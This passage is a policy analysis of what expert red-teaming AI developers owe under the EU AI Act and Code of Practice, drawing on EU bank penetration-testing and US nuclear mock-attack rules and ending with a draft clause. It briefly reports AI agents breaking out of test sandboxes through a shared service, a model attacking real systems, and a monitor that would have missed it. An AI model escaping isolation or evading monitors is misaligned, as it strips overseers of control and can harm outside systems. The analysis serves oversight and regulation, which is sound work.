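Under the Code, the premise fails for another reason. Signatories promise that their evaluations will be at least state of the art, and Samwald and colleagues require those evaluations to be rigorous. They suggest that a signatory can show rigor by, for example, using large enough samples or reporting how far human graders agreed. Other researchers should also be able to validate or reproduce the results. These criteria apply to a particular exercise rather than to expert red-teaming in general, so a regulator also has to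 judge how well the exercise was carried out.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) interprets the Code as also requiring evaluations to target specific risks, described in scenarios, and to match the way people are expected to use the model. A developer's excellent exercise on viruses therefore doesn't make its weak exercise on nerve agents state of the art.

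### Three definitions, different answers

The argument's conclusion also depends on the definition of the state of the art. The table compares four kinds of exercise under the German definition, the Commission's 2023 standardisation request and the Code.

| Exercise | German law | Standardisation request | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few experts question the model briefly | No: not an advanced process | Unlikely: nothing shows that people accept it as good practice | No |
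| The kind of expert panel that several leading developers use | Perhaps: depends on whether a more effective method is in use | Probably yes, if acceptance is wide enough | No: best practice at most |
| The strongest exercise that anyone has documented | Probably yes, if comparable exercises have succeeded | Unclear: few others may have adopted it | Yes, if it is at the forefront and goes beyond best practice |
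| A promising new technique that one research team has tried | Not before a successful trial in practice | No: still experimental | Possibly |

Only the weakest exercise gets roughly the same clear answer under all three definitions. The ordinary expert panel does best under the standardisation request, which was not written for general-purpose models, and worst under the Code, which was written for them.

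Under the Code, a developer's expert panels would no longer count as state of the art if all its rivals copied them, because the panels would then be only best practice. This makes sense if the Code's purpose is to keep developers improving, but it means that wide use can never prove that a method meets the Code's standard for evaluations.

### What a regulator could demand

Given the disagreement about the argument, a regulator could apply Article 55 to expert red-teaming in three ways, which lead to different results for three hypothetical developers. Alder runs only benchmarks. Birch gives two chemists an afternoon with its model. Cedar has a large panel of experts work for a month with a helpful-only version of its model, and documents everything.

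On one reading, expert red-teaming as such belongs to the state of the art. Alder is in breach for leaving it out, and Birch can't defend a poor exercise by saying that it did one. The regulator could demand proof that domain experts probed the model and a record of who they were, or an explanation if none did. This is easy to enforce because the first question is only whether experts probed the model.

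The text gives only indirect support for this reading. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't mention experts, so any duty to use them would have to come from the phrase "state of the art". The Code does require evaluation teams to include people with relevant domain knowledge, but Alder could reply that virologists wrote its benchmarks. Under the Code's recitals, alternative methods also deserve recognition if a provider can show that they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A fair regulator would therefore let Alder show that its benchmarks reveal as much as expert red-teaming would. Alder would probably struggle to show this, because fixed questions leave no way to follow up on a surprising answer.

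This reading also gives no measure of quality. The regulator could object to Birch's afternoon as plainly inadequate but would have little basis for choosing between a panel that worked for two weeks and one that worked for four.

If only the strongest documented form of expert red-teaming counts as state of the art, the regulator would compare every exercise with the best one on record. It could ask Birch to explain why its team was smaller than Cedar's, why its experts had less time and why it tested a different version. Signatories of the Code already have to keep justifications for their choice of methods, so the request would fit an existing duty. This reading is also closest to KAN's view that the state of the art lies above the industry's normal level.

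The strongest documented exercise is hard to identify because each published account covers some points in detail and omits others. A regulator could combine the best features of each into an ideal exercise, but nobody has published an account of running one. The ideal exercise would resemble KAN's example of an automatic machine for railway plates, which would probably protect workers best but doesn't yet exist in practice.

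Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) propose a way to settle such questions in a policy memo, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. They argue that the developers' own acceptance can't determine the state of the art if the term is to mean more than best practice. Scholars, civil society and independent experts should establish it through scientific debate. A measure would then have to pass three tests, which lead to mixed results for expert red-teaming:

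- *Availability* means that developers can actually adopt the measure. Expert red-teaming passes, since SecureBio and Deloitte, among others, already offer it.
- *Proportionality* means a good balance between effectiveness and burden. Nobody can judge this properly yet, because no one has published how many more dangers a larger or longer exercise finds.
- *Verifiability* means that people other than the developer can check the claims. Most published exercises fail, because they omit the number of experts and the hours.

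A developer could do much better on verifiability by giving the missing details to the AI Office, since the memo's proposal allows partial disclosure where a method is sensitive. The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) describes a register of state-of-the-art measures with restricted access to sensitive details. The AI Office would decide what enters the register, with advice from a scientific panel where necessary. This would settle who decides, which the Code leaves open.

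However, the comparison could lead companies to publish less. If Cedar's report sets the level for everyone, Cedar's next test becomes more expensive and its rivals have reason to resent the report. A confidential register would reduce this problem. The level would also keep changing. For a similar problem in workplace safety, KAN suggests requiring the state of the art when a company designs a new installation, with a separate standard for older plants if necessary. A regulator could likewise apply the newest level to new models without making developers repeat every test of old ones.

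**On one reading, no red-teaming counts as state of the art until a standardised protocol exists.** This reading relies on the word "standardised" in *Article 55* of the AI Act. If no shared protocol exists, even Cedar's exercise doesn't follow one, so Alder, Birch and Cedar are all in the same position. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the problem well: the Act "formalizes evaluation as a legal obligation without stabilizing its technical meaning", which leaves providers to define it themselves.

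This description is accurate, but its legal consequences would be strange. Either every developer would be in breach for not following a protocol that nobody has written, or the duty would have no force until someone wrote one. The regulator could still require developers to conduct and document some kind of adversarial testing. But it couldn't say much about the quality of expert red-teaming, and it would struggle to defend a fine for not following an unwritten protocol.

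European product law doesn't excuse manufacturers when no standard exists. KAN quotes the Commission's guide to product rules, which tells them to develop solutions in line with general engineering or scientific knowledge. The guide doesn't govern AI models, but the same approach would suit Article 55. If no duty applied until a protocol was finished, the developers helping to write it would have little reason to hurry. They might also agree only on what the least ambitious among them already did. KAN warns standards committees against this, since the lowest common denominator is often much easier to find than the state of the art.

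The regulator can combine the other two readings. It can treat the complete absence of experts as a breach unless the developer proves that an alternative works as well, and it can judge the quality of an exercise against the best documented ones. This answers the developer's argument, because expert red-teaming can then be necessary without being sufficient. Whether a particular exercise is state of the art depends on its design and results.

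### When the model knows more than the tester

All of this assumes that human experts are still good at finding dangers. On SecureBio's virology questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three times as high as the human experts. An expert may not recognise a dangerous idea that she doesn't understand, and an automated attacker can try thousands of approaches in the time she takes to try one. Developers that still rely on people talking to a model might then be behind the state of the art, even if the whole industry does the same.

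Probing a model is a different task from answering test questions, though, because a red-teamer has no answer key and must decide what to ask and whether a new answer would work. SecureBio's experts made such a judgement when they doubted Astra's answer on DNA screening, which had received full marks on the benchmark. Neither OpenAI nor SecureBio has reported a laboratory test of that answer, so the benchmark may have been right and the experts wrong, and it will become harder to tell which is right as models improve.

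The objection is stronger against experts who work without AI. Under the Code, testers must be at least as good as likely attackers at getting the most out of a model, and an attacker can use other AI models to plan his questions and check the answers. A virologist working without such help would be weaker than the attacker she is supposed to imitate. If she used these models too, her work would still fully count as red-teaming, as long as her judgement guided it.

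AI assistants have their own blind spots. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have misjudged Mythos 5's attack on real systems in the same way the model did. If a developer uses one of its models to test another, both may overlook the same danger, so a model from a different company might be a better assistant.

To find out which testers are best, researchers could plant dangers in a set of models and have experts alone, an AI system alone, and experts with AI help each test the same set. If the AI system alone found at least as many dangers as the experts with AI help, a developer would have a good case for replacing the experts.

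That may happen much sooner in some fields than in others. Cyber specialists already spend much of their time building tests and reading logs while the model works alone. It will probably happen latest in nuclear weapons design, because the most important knowledge is secret and models have had less chance to learn it.

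## How financial and nuclear security law fix a minimum for expert attack tests

Legislators have already set minimum terms for two kinds of expert test in which the testers must improvise. EU law requires large financial firms to let specialists attack their live computer systems, and US law requires nuclear power plants to defend against mock commando attacks. A fixed script would make either test unrealistic because real attackers wouldn't follow it, so the rules mostly cover who attacks, under what conditions, and what happens afterwards.

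### Attack tests on financial firms

Articles 26 and 27 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) require selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. An ordinary penetration test often examines a single system, whereas a threat-led test imitates a targeted attack on the whole firm, including its staff. The testers base their attack on research into who might target the firm, and they carry it out on live systems.

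DORA describes the testers in general terms, for example as being of the "highest suitability and reputability". Its technical standards, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), contain the numerical requirements. These standards follow TIBER-EU, an older European framework for the same kind of test.

By default, the duty covers banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, the largest payment firms, insurers and trading venues, and the institutions that clear trades or keep central records of securities. For example, it covers a payment firm that handled more than 150 billion euros in each of the previous two years. The authorities can exempt a firm if a test isn't justified, require a firm outside these groups to test, or ask a firm to test more or less often than every three years.

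Suppose the authority orders a test at a large bank. A small control team inside the bank manages the test and has six months to define its scope, including preliminary "flags", the objectives the testers will try to reach, such as a database behind the payment system. The bank's defenders aren't told about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. An outside intelligence firm then typically spends about four weeks finding out who might attack the bank and what attackers could learn about it, from staff passwords to lookalike web addresses. The firm proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team chooses at least three. One may involve an imagined future threat, but the others must be based on the firm's intelligence.

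The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The authority approves the plan beforehand, and the testers report progress every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the defences further in. (A leg-up could have got Mythos Preview past the office network in AISI's Cooling Tower test.)

An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments and must supply five references. In exceptional circumstances a bank may hire people who don't meet these conditions, if it takes and records measures against the added risk.

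A bank can use its own staff as testers if the authority approves. The team must have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the bank or its group's IT provider for the past 12 months. The intelligence firm must still be external. Every third test needs external testers, so a bank that tests every three years could go nine years between external tests. Banks that the EU classifies as significant may use only external testers.

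The testers deliver their report within four weeks of the end of the attack. They list the flags they reached and missed, which routes and techniques worked and which failed, the leg-ups they received and any departures from the plan. Within ten weeks, testers and defenders replay the attack together. The bank later sends the authority a summary and a plan for fixing each weakness.

The authority then issues an attestation that the bank followed the rules, so that authorities in other member states can recognise the test. It records the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack in days and whether the bank used its own staff. It was apparently also meant to show whether the bank hired testers under the exception, but the clause refers to a paragraph that doesn't exist in the final text. The attestation needn't contain a grade, so a bank can receive an attestation even if its defences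 failed badly.

The 12-week minimum counts calendar time rather than hours worked. Three testers working 40 hours a week would put in 1,440 hours over that period. If each spent only one eight-hour day a week on the bank, they would put in 288 hours and still meet the minimum. The authority's staff can object, since they review the schedule and must agree to end the attack, but the rule itself doesn't stop a firm from buying a test with so little work.

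### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

A bank's testers research a hypothetical attacker for each test, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the attacker for nuclear plants in advance, in a rule called the design basis threat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the rule specifies the most severe attack a plant's guards must be able to repel. Since a revision in 2007, the NRC has assumed the attackers may split into several teams and enter at several points.

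The definition also limits what the plant's owner has to prepare for. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC raised the assumed size of the attacking force but never required defences against jets or drones, according to Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a long-standing critic of the agency (*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, 2026).

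*Security evaluations*, a section Congress added to the U.S. Code in 2005, requires the NRC to evaluate the guards at least once every three years. The evaluation must include "force-on-force" exercises, which are mock attacks that simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable.

The NRC spends two weeks at the plant for each evaluation. In the first week, inspectors study the defences and write a scenario. The mock attackers turn this into a detailed plan and rehearse it, and the plant can object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. In the second week, the attackers and guards stage a mock battle with laser equipment and blanks. The attackers try to reach a "target set", a group of components that the plant must protect to prevent serious damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel.

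The NRC rates the exercise ineffective if the attackers "destroy" or compromise every component in the set, effective if the guards stop them, and indeterminate if something such as a mistake by the exercise controllers skewed the result. The penalty for failing is mild, because an ineffective exercise counts as a finding of very low safety significance, which the plant has to correct, as the NRC's executive director explains in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026).

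### Who plays the attacker

By 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, had hired the security company Wackenhut to supply and manage the mock attackers. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) complained to the NRC that Wackenhut also guarded 30 of the country's 64 plants, and called this a "blatant conflict of interest". At those plants, the company would be testing its own guards, and a weak attack would make them look good.

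The NRC accepted the arrangement on conditions. In a reply to POGO, it listed three promises from the industry: the manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, the attackers would come from all sites, including those guarded by competitors, and nobody would take part in an exercise at his own plant. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* also describes standards for the attackers' training, tactics, firearms skills and fitness. These measures addressed individual loyalties but not the company's interest, since its chief executive was still responsible for both attackers and guards. The NRC's inspector general examined how the agency had handled the conflict, and Congress included in the 2005 law a duty to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

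The NRC now counts independent attackers, standardised laser equipment and scenarios written by the agency as its three main safeguards. The attackers' independence is limited, because the Nuclear Energy Institute manages one of the two attack teams and the plant operators Entergy and NextEra manage the other, while NRC inspectors and advisers from the US military's special operations command watch. Secrecy matters too. *Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2006 report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, drew on three inspections that GAO staff watched. In one mock attack, a leak about the scenario may have helped the guards.

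In April 2026 the NRC decided to give up its leading role (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Plants will have a larger part in writing the scenarios, and after the current three-year cycle the NRC will only observe one exercise that the plant runs itself. The agency doesn't currently apply its three safeguards to plant-run exercises. The results will be used to learn and correct weaknesses, without the old ratings.

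Lyman considers the change legally dubious. The Turkish news outlet Habertürk reports in *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor* that the NRC replied that conflicts of interest are much less of a concern once plants no longer pass or fail. That is partly right, because a plant has less to gain from an easy attack if nobody grades it. But the plant still has a financial reason to prefer an easy attack, which reveals fewer weaknesses that it must pay to correct.

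### Numbers, process and discretion

The table lists what each regime prescribes and what it leaves to the testers. For nuclear plants, it describes the exercises that the NRC still runs.

| | Financial firms in the EU | Nuclear plants in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed as a number | Three years between tests, unless the authority changes it; 12 weeks of attack; three testers; three scenarios; years of experience, assignments and references | Three years between evaluations |
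| Fixed as a process | Outside intelligence; approval of scope and plan; secrecy towards the defenders; reports, repair plan and attestation | Design basis threat; control of conflicts of interest; NRC approval of the attack plan; rating by target set |
| Left to the testers | Routes to the flags and choice of techniques, within agreed limits | Detailed plan of attack, within the scenario |

The EU rules set many more numbers than the US statute, which fixes only the interval between tests and leaves almost everything else to the NRC. None of the EU numbers prescribes what a tester must try, so a team can spend all 12 weeks on attacks that nobody had thought of when the Commission wrote the rules.

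The minimum that the NRC set for itself has been easier to lower than the one in the statute. The statute's three-year interval has stayed the same since 2005, but the NRC has cut the number of exercises it leads in each evaluation from three to two, and in January 2026 to one, with its inspectors watching a plant-run exercise in place of the second. King proposed going back to two, arguing that a single exercise can end quickly or test only one line of attack, but the commissioners refused. The dispute over plant-run exercises shows that even the statute leaves room for argument about what counts as an evaluation.

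### Whether the minimums improved anything

The best figures come from the nuclear exercises. Before 2001 the NRC ran a programme of mock attacks that no statute required. Lyman reports that by 1998 it had tested 57 of 68 plants, and that 27 of those tested (47 per cent) had failed to stop the attackers, although the owners had strengthened security beforehand. He puts the recent failure rate at about 5 to 10 per cent a year. *Nuclear Plant War Games Highlight Security Risks*, an undated trade article from Energy Digital, cites the NRC for a similar result in one earlier year, when attacks succeeded at 2 of 24 plants.

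A fall this large is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show how much the legal minimum contributed. Plants spent more on security after September 2001 for several reasons, including stricter rules. But the NRC also made the imagined attacker stronger, which should have raised the failure rate.

The number of exercises affects the figures as well. If a plant has a 5 per cent chance of failing each exercise and the results are independent, its chance of failing at least one of three is

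1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 0.14

With a single exercise, the figure is 5 per cent. Cutting the exercises from three to one would therefore make the plants look almost three times as safe without any change in their defences.

There is better evidence that the exercises reveal weaknesses that paperwork doesn't. NRC staff wrote in 2026 that weaknesses had become less common, but that exercises still revealed some that inspectors couldn't readily see in security plans, even at plants the NRC had tested many times. The staff have an interest in defending their programme, but their account is plausible, since a written plan can't show whether guards will shoot at one another in the confusion of an attack. The NRC says its observations have led to advice on preventing this.

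The tests also improved in quality around the time the law set a minimum. In 2003 GAO had urged the NRC to make mock attacks compulsory and to use the full strength of the design basis threat. The NRC began holding exercises every three years in November 2004, and GAO found in 2006 that it had significantly improved the programme. Most of this happened before Congress acted, so the law probably did more to preserve the improvement than to cause it. The NRC had ended its earlier programme in 1998 under industry pressure, and restored it only after staff leaked their objections to the press. It has completed seven cycles of exercises since the 2005 law.

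There are also signs that the minimum is becoming the norm. The law allows the NRC to hold its evaluations more often than every three years, but the NRC keeps to that interval. (Plants also run their own exercises every year.) The design basis threat is the least that guards must be able to defend against, but it also limits the mock attackers, since the plant can object to anything that goes beyond it. The NRC now wants to limit the attackers further, with a scoring method that caps how many features of the threat one scenario may combine. Industry representatives are developing the method, and NRC staff will review it.

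The aim of saving time and resources explains part of this. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that King's proposal would have cut the average inspection time for mock attacks from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) presents the wider reform as a way to meet the same inspection goals with about half the resources. If the ratings disappear, outsiders will struggle to check whether the reform met those goals, because they will no longer have a failure rate to compare.

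It is too early to judge the EU's binding minimum for financial firms, because the technical standards took effect in July 2025 and a single test can take more than a year if the firm uses all the time allowed for preparation and reports. The Commission bases the 12-week minimum on experience under TIBER-EU, but its regulation contains no data on how much less a shorter attack would find. The attack's length must also be proportionate to the scope of the test and the size and complexity of the firm, so a large bank that stops after exactly 12 weeks hasn't necessarily done enough.

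### Known targets and unknown dangers

Both regimes are easier to apply than a similar rule for AI models would be, because the testers know what they are trying to reach. A bank's control team can name the payment database, and a nuclear plant can list the components that keep the reactor safe. If skilled attackers fail to reach these targets, that is evidence of how well the bank or plant protects them.

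Nobody can draw up such a list for a new model, because its dangerous abilities are not known in advance. A developer can set flags only for the dangers it has thought of, so if testers reach none of them in 12 weeks, that is little evidence about any other danger. Cyber tests of AI models come closest to the banking regime because the testers plant the flags themselves, but a model may still have abilities that attacking the simulated network doesn't require.

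The attacker is also harder to define for AI. Intelligence firms can study criminals who have attacked other banks, and the NRC can draw on real armed assaults, but there is little experience of people causing mass harm with an AI model. Even with such experience, a fixed definition can miss a new method. Before September 2001, according to Lyman, planners worried mainly about vehicle bombs and ground assaults, not hijacked airliners. The banking rules partly address this problem by allowing one scenario about a threat that doesn't yet exist.

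## What minimum a legal duty on AI developers could fix

EU rules for banks set how many testers must attack and for how long. AI law has nothing as definite, but the Code of Practice comes close on some points. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what developers must disclose about their tests and who may check them.

### What the Code of Practice fixes

In Appendix 3.4 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues set terms for the teams that evaluate a model. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the hazard. The appendix lists three "indicative" qualifications, and any one of them is enough:

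- a relevant doctorate, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that passed peer review or came into wide use
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The list covers technical expertise "and/or" domain knowledge, so it doesn't settle how many members of a team must know the hazard, and a team of nine programmers and one virologist might be enough.

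The team must also have adequate time. The Code says, only as an example, that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most risks and methods. This period includes design, debugging and analysis, so a team could spend 17 days preparing and writing up and only three probing the model. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 business days from first access to final report, and only six remained once the revised versions had arrived. OpenAI has signed the Code, but the short test doesn't prove a breach, since OpenAI's own staff may have had longer.

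On access, the Code mentions the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". A developer that has never trained a helpful-only version apparently doesn't have to make one.

Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators with significant expertise in the hazard and experience in testing models. Under one of two exceptions, a developer doesn't need them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises this as a model "already proven comparably safe", but the Code requires less than proof. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no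 difference likely to make it more dangerous. The reference model can predate the Code's publication in July 2025, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore skip external evaluation of a new model even if outsiders never tested the reference model.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable if experts are scarce, but the developer writes the call, and poor pay or a restrictive contract could deter everyone suitable from answering.

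CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that may influence expectations worldwide. But words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave much of that minimum undefined. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that it contains no key performance indicators, that none should be expected in the final text, and that the drafters sharpened the reporting duties instead.

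### What the American states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model.

| Law | Testing and disclosure | Outside check | Applies from |
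|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, release reports and quarterly summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models; the framework describes the use of outside testers | No compulsory audit | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | No compulsory audit | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53 | Compulsory annual audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
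| California, SB 813 | No testing duty | Voluntary state approval for expert verifiers | 1 January 2027 |
| California, AB 1405 | No testing duty | Registration, independence and reporting rules for auditors | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) notes that the use of outside testers in California and New York is a "self-described policy commitment". Illinois goes further by barring the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and the developer from making payment depend on the result. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

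But the Illinois auditor doesn't red-team the model. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the audit confirms that companies comply "with their own standards". If a developer's framework promises only a short test by its own staff, the company passes on that point once the auditor confirms that the test took place. The auditor needs access to people who understand frontier model safety, but doesn't need access to a virologist.

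California's two newer laws regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that under AB 1405, auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise in AI risks apply for state approval as "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. But if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives developers some reason to pay for one.

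In September 2026 California's governor also ordered recommendations, due by 16 November, on whether verifiers should work inside the companies and independently check their risk assessments.

As the law firms describe them, none of these laws specifies how many experts must take part, what qualifications testers need or how long a test must last. Illinois will have an auditor but no minimum to check against. The Code has something close to a minimum, but the AI Office has to check compliance itself. A legal minimum would give an auditor like the one in Illinois something measurable to check.

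### Which elements can be numbers

A number is useful in a law only if an outsider can check it, meeting it makes a worthless red-teaming exercise less likely, and it will still make sense in a few years. Where the right choice depends on the model, the law can still require the developer to explain its choice. For a few elements of red-teaming, nobody yet knows what a good choice would be.

| Form of rule | Elements it suits |
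|---|---|
| A number | Basic expertise, experts per hazard, hours, storage of records, longest gap between tests |
| A yes-or-no rule | Model versions, independence, list of facts to publish, check on isolation |
| A duty to justify | Mix of specialisms, computing budget, threat scenarios, baseline, smaller changes to a model |
| Not yet | Technical means of isolation, a standard attacker for biology, a common size for baseline groups |

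### Experts and hours

The Code's threshold for expertise, a doctorate or three years of relevant work, would be workable because anyone can check it against a CV. A rule can require these credentials only for a core group of experts and let the developer add anyone else. It can also allow documented exceptions, as the banking rules do. Both measures address the usual objection, raised in industry comments on the Code's draft, that credentials exclude able people. RAND's study supports that objection, since the best attack plan came from a team with no biological or operational experience.

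A legal duty could also fix the number of experts per hazard, but the number would be a convention. The banking rules require three testers. For AI models, calculations of team size suggest that adding people is better than adding hours, but they depend on the correlation between sessions, which nobody has measured. Requiring five domain experts per hazard would at least prevent one person's blind spots from deciding the result. All five must be experts in that hazard, because extra virologists can't make up for a missing chemist. Whether the biology team needs a specialist in bacteria as well as viruses depends on the scenarios, so the developer should justify its choice of specialists.

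Would there be enough experts? Suppose that 15 developers each release two models a year, and that five experts work 40 hours on each of three hazards. The total is

15 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 40 = 18,000 hours a year

That is about 11 people working full-time. Each hazard would have 150 places a year to fill, which 25 experts could cover by taking six each. Thirty-six virologists supplied the human scores for just one of the benchmarks in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. Red-teaming is more demanding, and some experts won't want to work for several rival developers or sign their contracts. The scarcity of experts is therefore a good reason to keep the minimum low, but not to leave it out.

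The duty should set a minimum number of hours per expert as well as a number of days. The days give the team time to design the test and analyse the results, and the hours ensure that someone probes the model. In cyber, the hours should include building the test and reading logs, because these tasks are much of the specialists' work. A fixed computing budget would go out of date much faster than these time minimums. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so it would be better to require developers to show that performance had levelled off or explain why they stopped testing earlier.

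The hours could also become outdated as AI assistants make experts faster. California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025). A legislature could put the duty to use experts in the statute and the numbers in an annex that the regulator reviews annually. The American nuclear exercises suggest that the regulator should have to publish evidence before lowering any of these numbers, because the nuclear regulator found it easy to lower the ones it had set for itself.

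### Model versions, scenarios and baselines

The duty can include a yes-or-no rule that experts test both the model version with the fewest safeguards and the version planned for release. The rule should close the loophole created by the Code's words "if it exists" by requiring a developer without a helpful-only version to make one or show that refusals didn't hide any abilities. A developer that has such a version should still report how often it refused, since Anthropic's helpful-only model sometimes considered refusing.

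A legal duty can define a threat scenario in numbers only if the attacker is well understood. The Code does this for theft of model weights, describing outside attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on the operation. Security firms have seen many such groups. There are not enough known cases of attackers using AI to make a biological weapon to support a similar definition, and a poor one could limit the testers, as the standard attacker does at nuclear plants. The developer should therefore choose and justify the scenarios for biology and chemistry.

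It should also leave experts some time to test outside those scenarios. The Code already requires "open-ended testing" to find unexpected behaviour, but doesn't specify how much.

For baselines, too, the law has to require developers to justify their choice, because not every finding needs a comparison with people who don't have the model. Where one is needed, the size of the groups depends on the smallest effect that would matter. Nobody has agreed on what that effect is, so a fixed number of participants would be arbitrary.

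The law could still require the developer to state before the test what it will compare the model with. It could also forbid the developer from using only its own previous model, because that would let the accepted risk grow with each release. The Code requires less, since a developer reports how scores compare with human baselines only "where applicable".

### Independence and isolation

Legislators have already written usable rules on independence. Illinois' ban on financial interests and result-dependent payment could apply to red-teamers almost unchanged. The Code's definition of "independent external" goes further and excludes anyone financially dependent on the developer, but it doesn't specify when ordinary fees become dependence. An evaluator that earns 80 per cent of its income from one company has a strong reason not to upset it. A legislature could cap that share, though a strict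 cap would exclude new evaluators with only one or two customers. Publishing the share might be a better start.

Independent testers also need to be able to publish. Under the Code, developers must give some outside evaluators free access after a model's release, and can't block or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. That rule could easily also cover tests before release.

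A legal minimum for isolation is harder to set. Appendix 4 of the Code lists sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, among its security measures for the model, as a way to stop it from copying itself out. The Code has no similar rule to protect people outside the test. The incidents of July 2026 showed that this protection is also necessary. They don't show which barriers would be enough, because OpenAI's agents got out through a shared service that was supposed to be safe. A law that named a particular barrier could soon require one that no longer works.

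A law could require someone other than the builders to check the test environment's isolation before each series of runs, and a person to watch the test who is able to stop it. It could also require a written reason for any internet access. The isolation check should catch mistakes like Irregular's, where everybody believed an open connection was closed.

Laws that require incident reports may not make up for a missing rule on isolation. Under Illinois' definition, as Latham & Watkins describe it, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The July break-ins might therefore not have qualified, unless the models had deceived their developers in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Code covers cyberattacks more directly. It requires a first report within five days if a model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity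 breach. California's governor has asked for recommendations on adding loss-of-control events to his state's definition.

### Records, publication and repetition

Records are the easiest element to fix. The Code requires developers to keep their documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, and AB 1405 requires auditors to keep theirs for ten years. The harder question is how much of it a regulator should see. Under the Code, a developer's report to the AI Office contains at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Suppose that an exercise has 150 sessions and three of them produced a dangerous answer. The chance that five random sessions include at least one of the three is

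1 − (145 × 144 × 143) / (150 × 149 × 148) ≈ 0.10

The regulator would need 95 of the 150 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The Code partly solves this by also requiring developers to submit any runs that materially affect their understanding of a risk, and more samples on request. But developers decide which runs qualify. A duty to store every session and let the regulator choose would be simple and more reliable.

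The public currently receives much less. The Code requires a published summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. In the American states, large developers must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but readers still can't learn from this whether a chemist took part. A legal minimum could require developers to publish a few facts, such as the number of experts per hazard, their fields, their hours and the model versions they tested.

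The objection that disclosure helps attackers applies mainly to prompts and weaknesses, not to the number of testers. An attacker could still see where to start if a table showed that ten people tested the biology safeguards and nobody tested the chemistry ones, but this is a reason to require a decent test for every hazard. The developer should give testers' names only to the regulator, because known weapons experts could become targets for threats or recruitment.

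The law needs to set a time limit for repeating tests and list the events that require a new one. Developers under the Code update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies. If a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, they must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches the market. New tools, further training and more computing power per answer can trigger an update. These terms are sensible, but whether a model has "materially" changed is a judgement, so a developer that decides against a new test should record why. A regulator can then check the reason if the model later does something unexpected.

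### A model clause

The following clause combines these elements. It leaves out harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the Code covers, because it is unclear who the domain experts would be. It also leaves out nuclear weapon design, where only governments can supply fully qualified testers.

> 1. Before it releases a covered model, or a change that could make the model more dangerous or weaken its safeguards, the developer shall have domain experts red-team it for biological, chemical and cyber hazards. It may skip this only if experts have already tested a model under this clause that is at least as capable and has no stronger safeguards.
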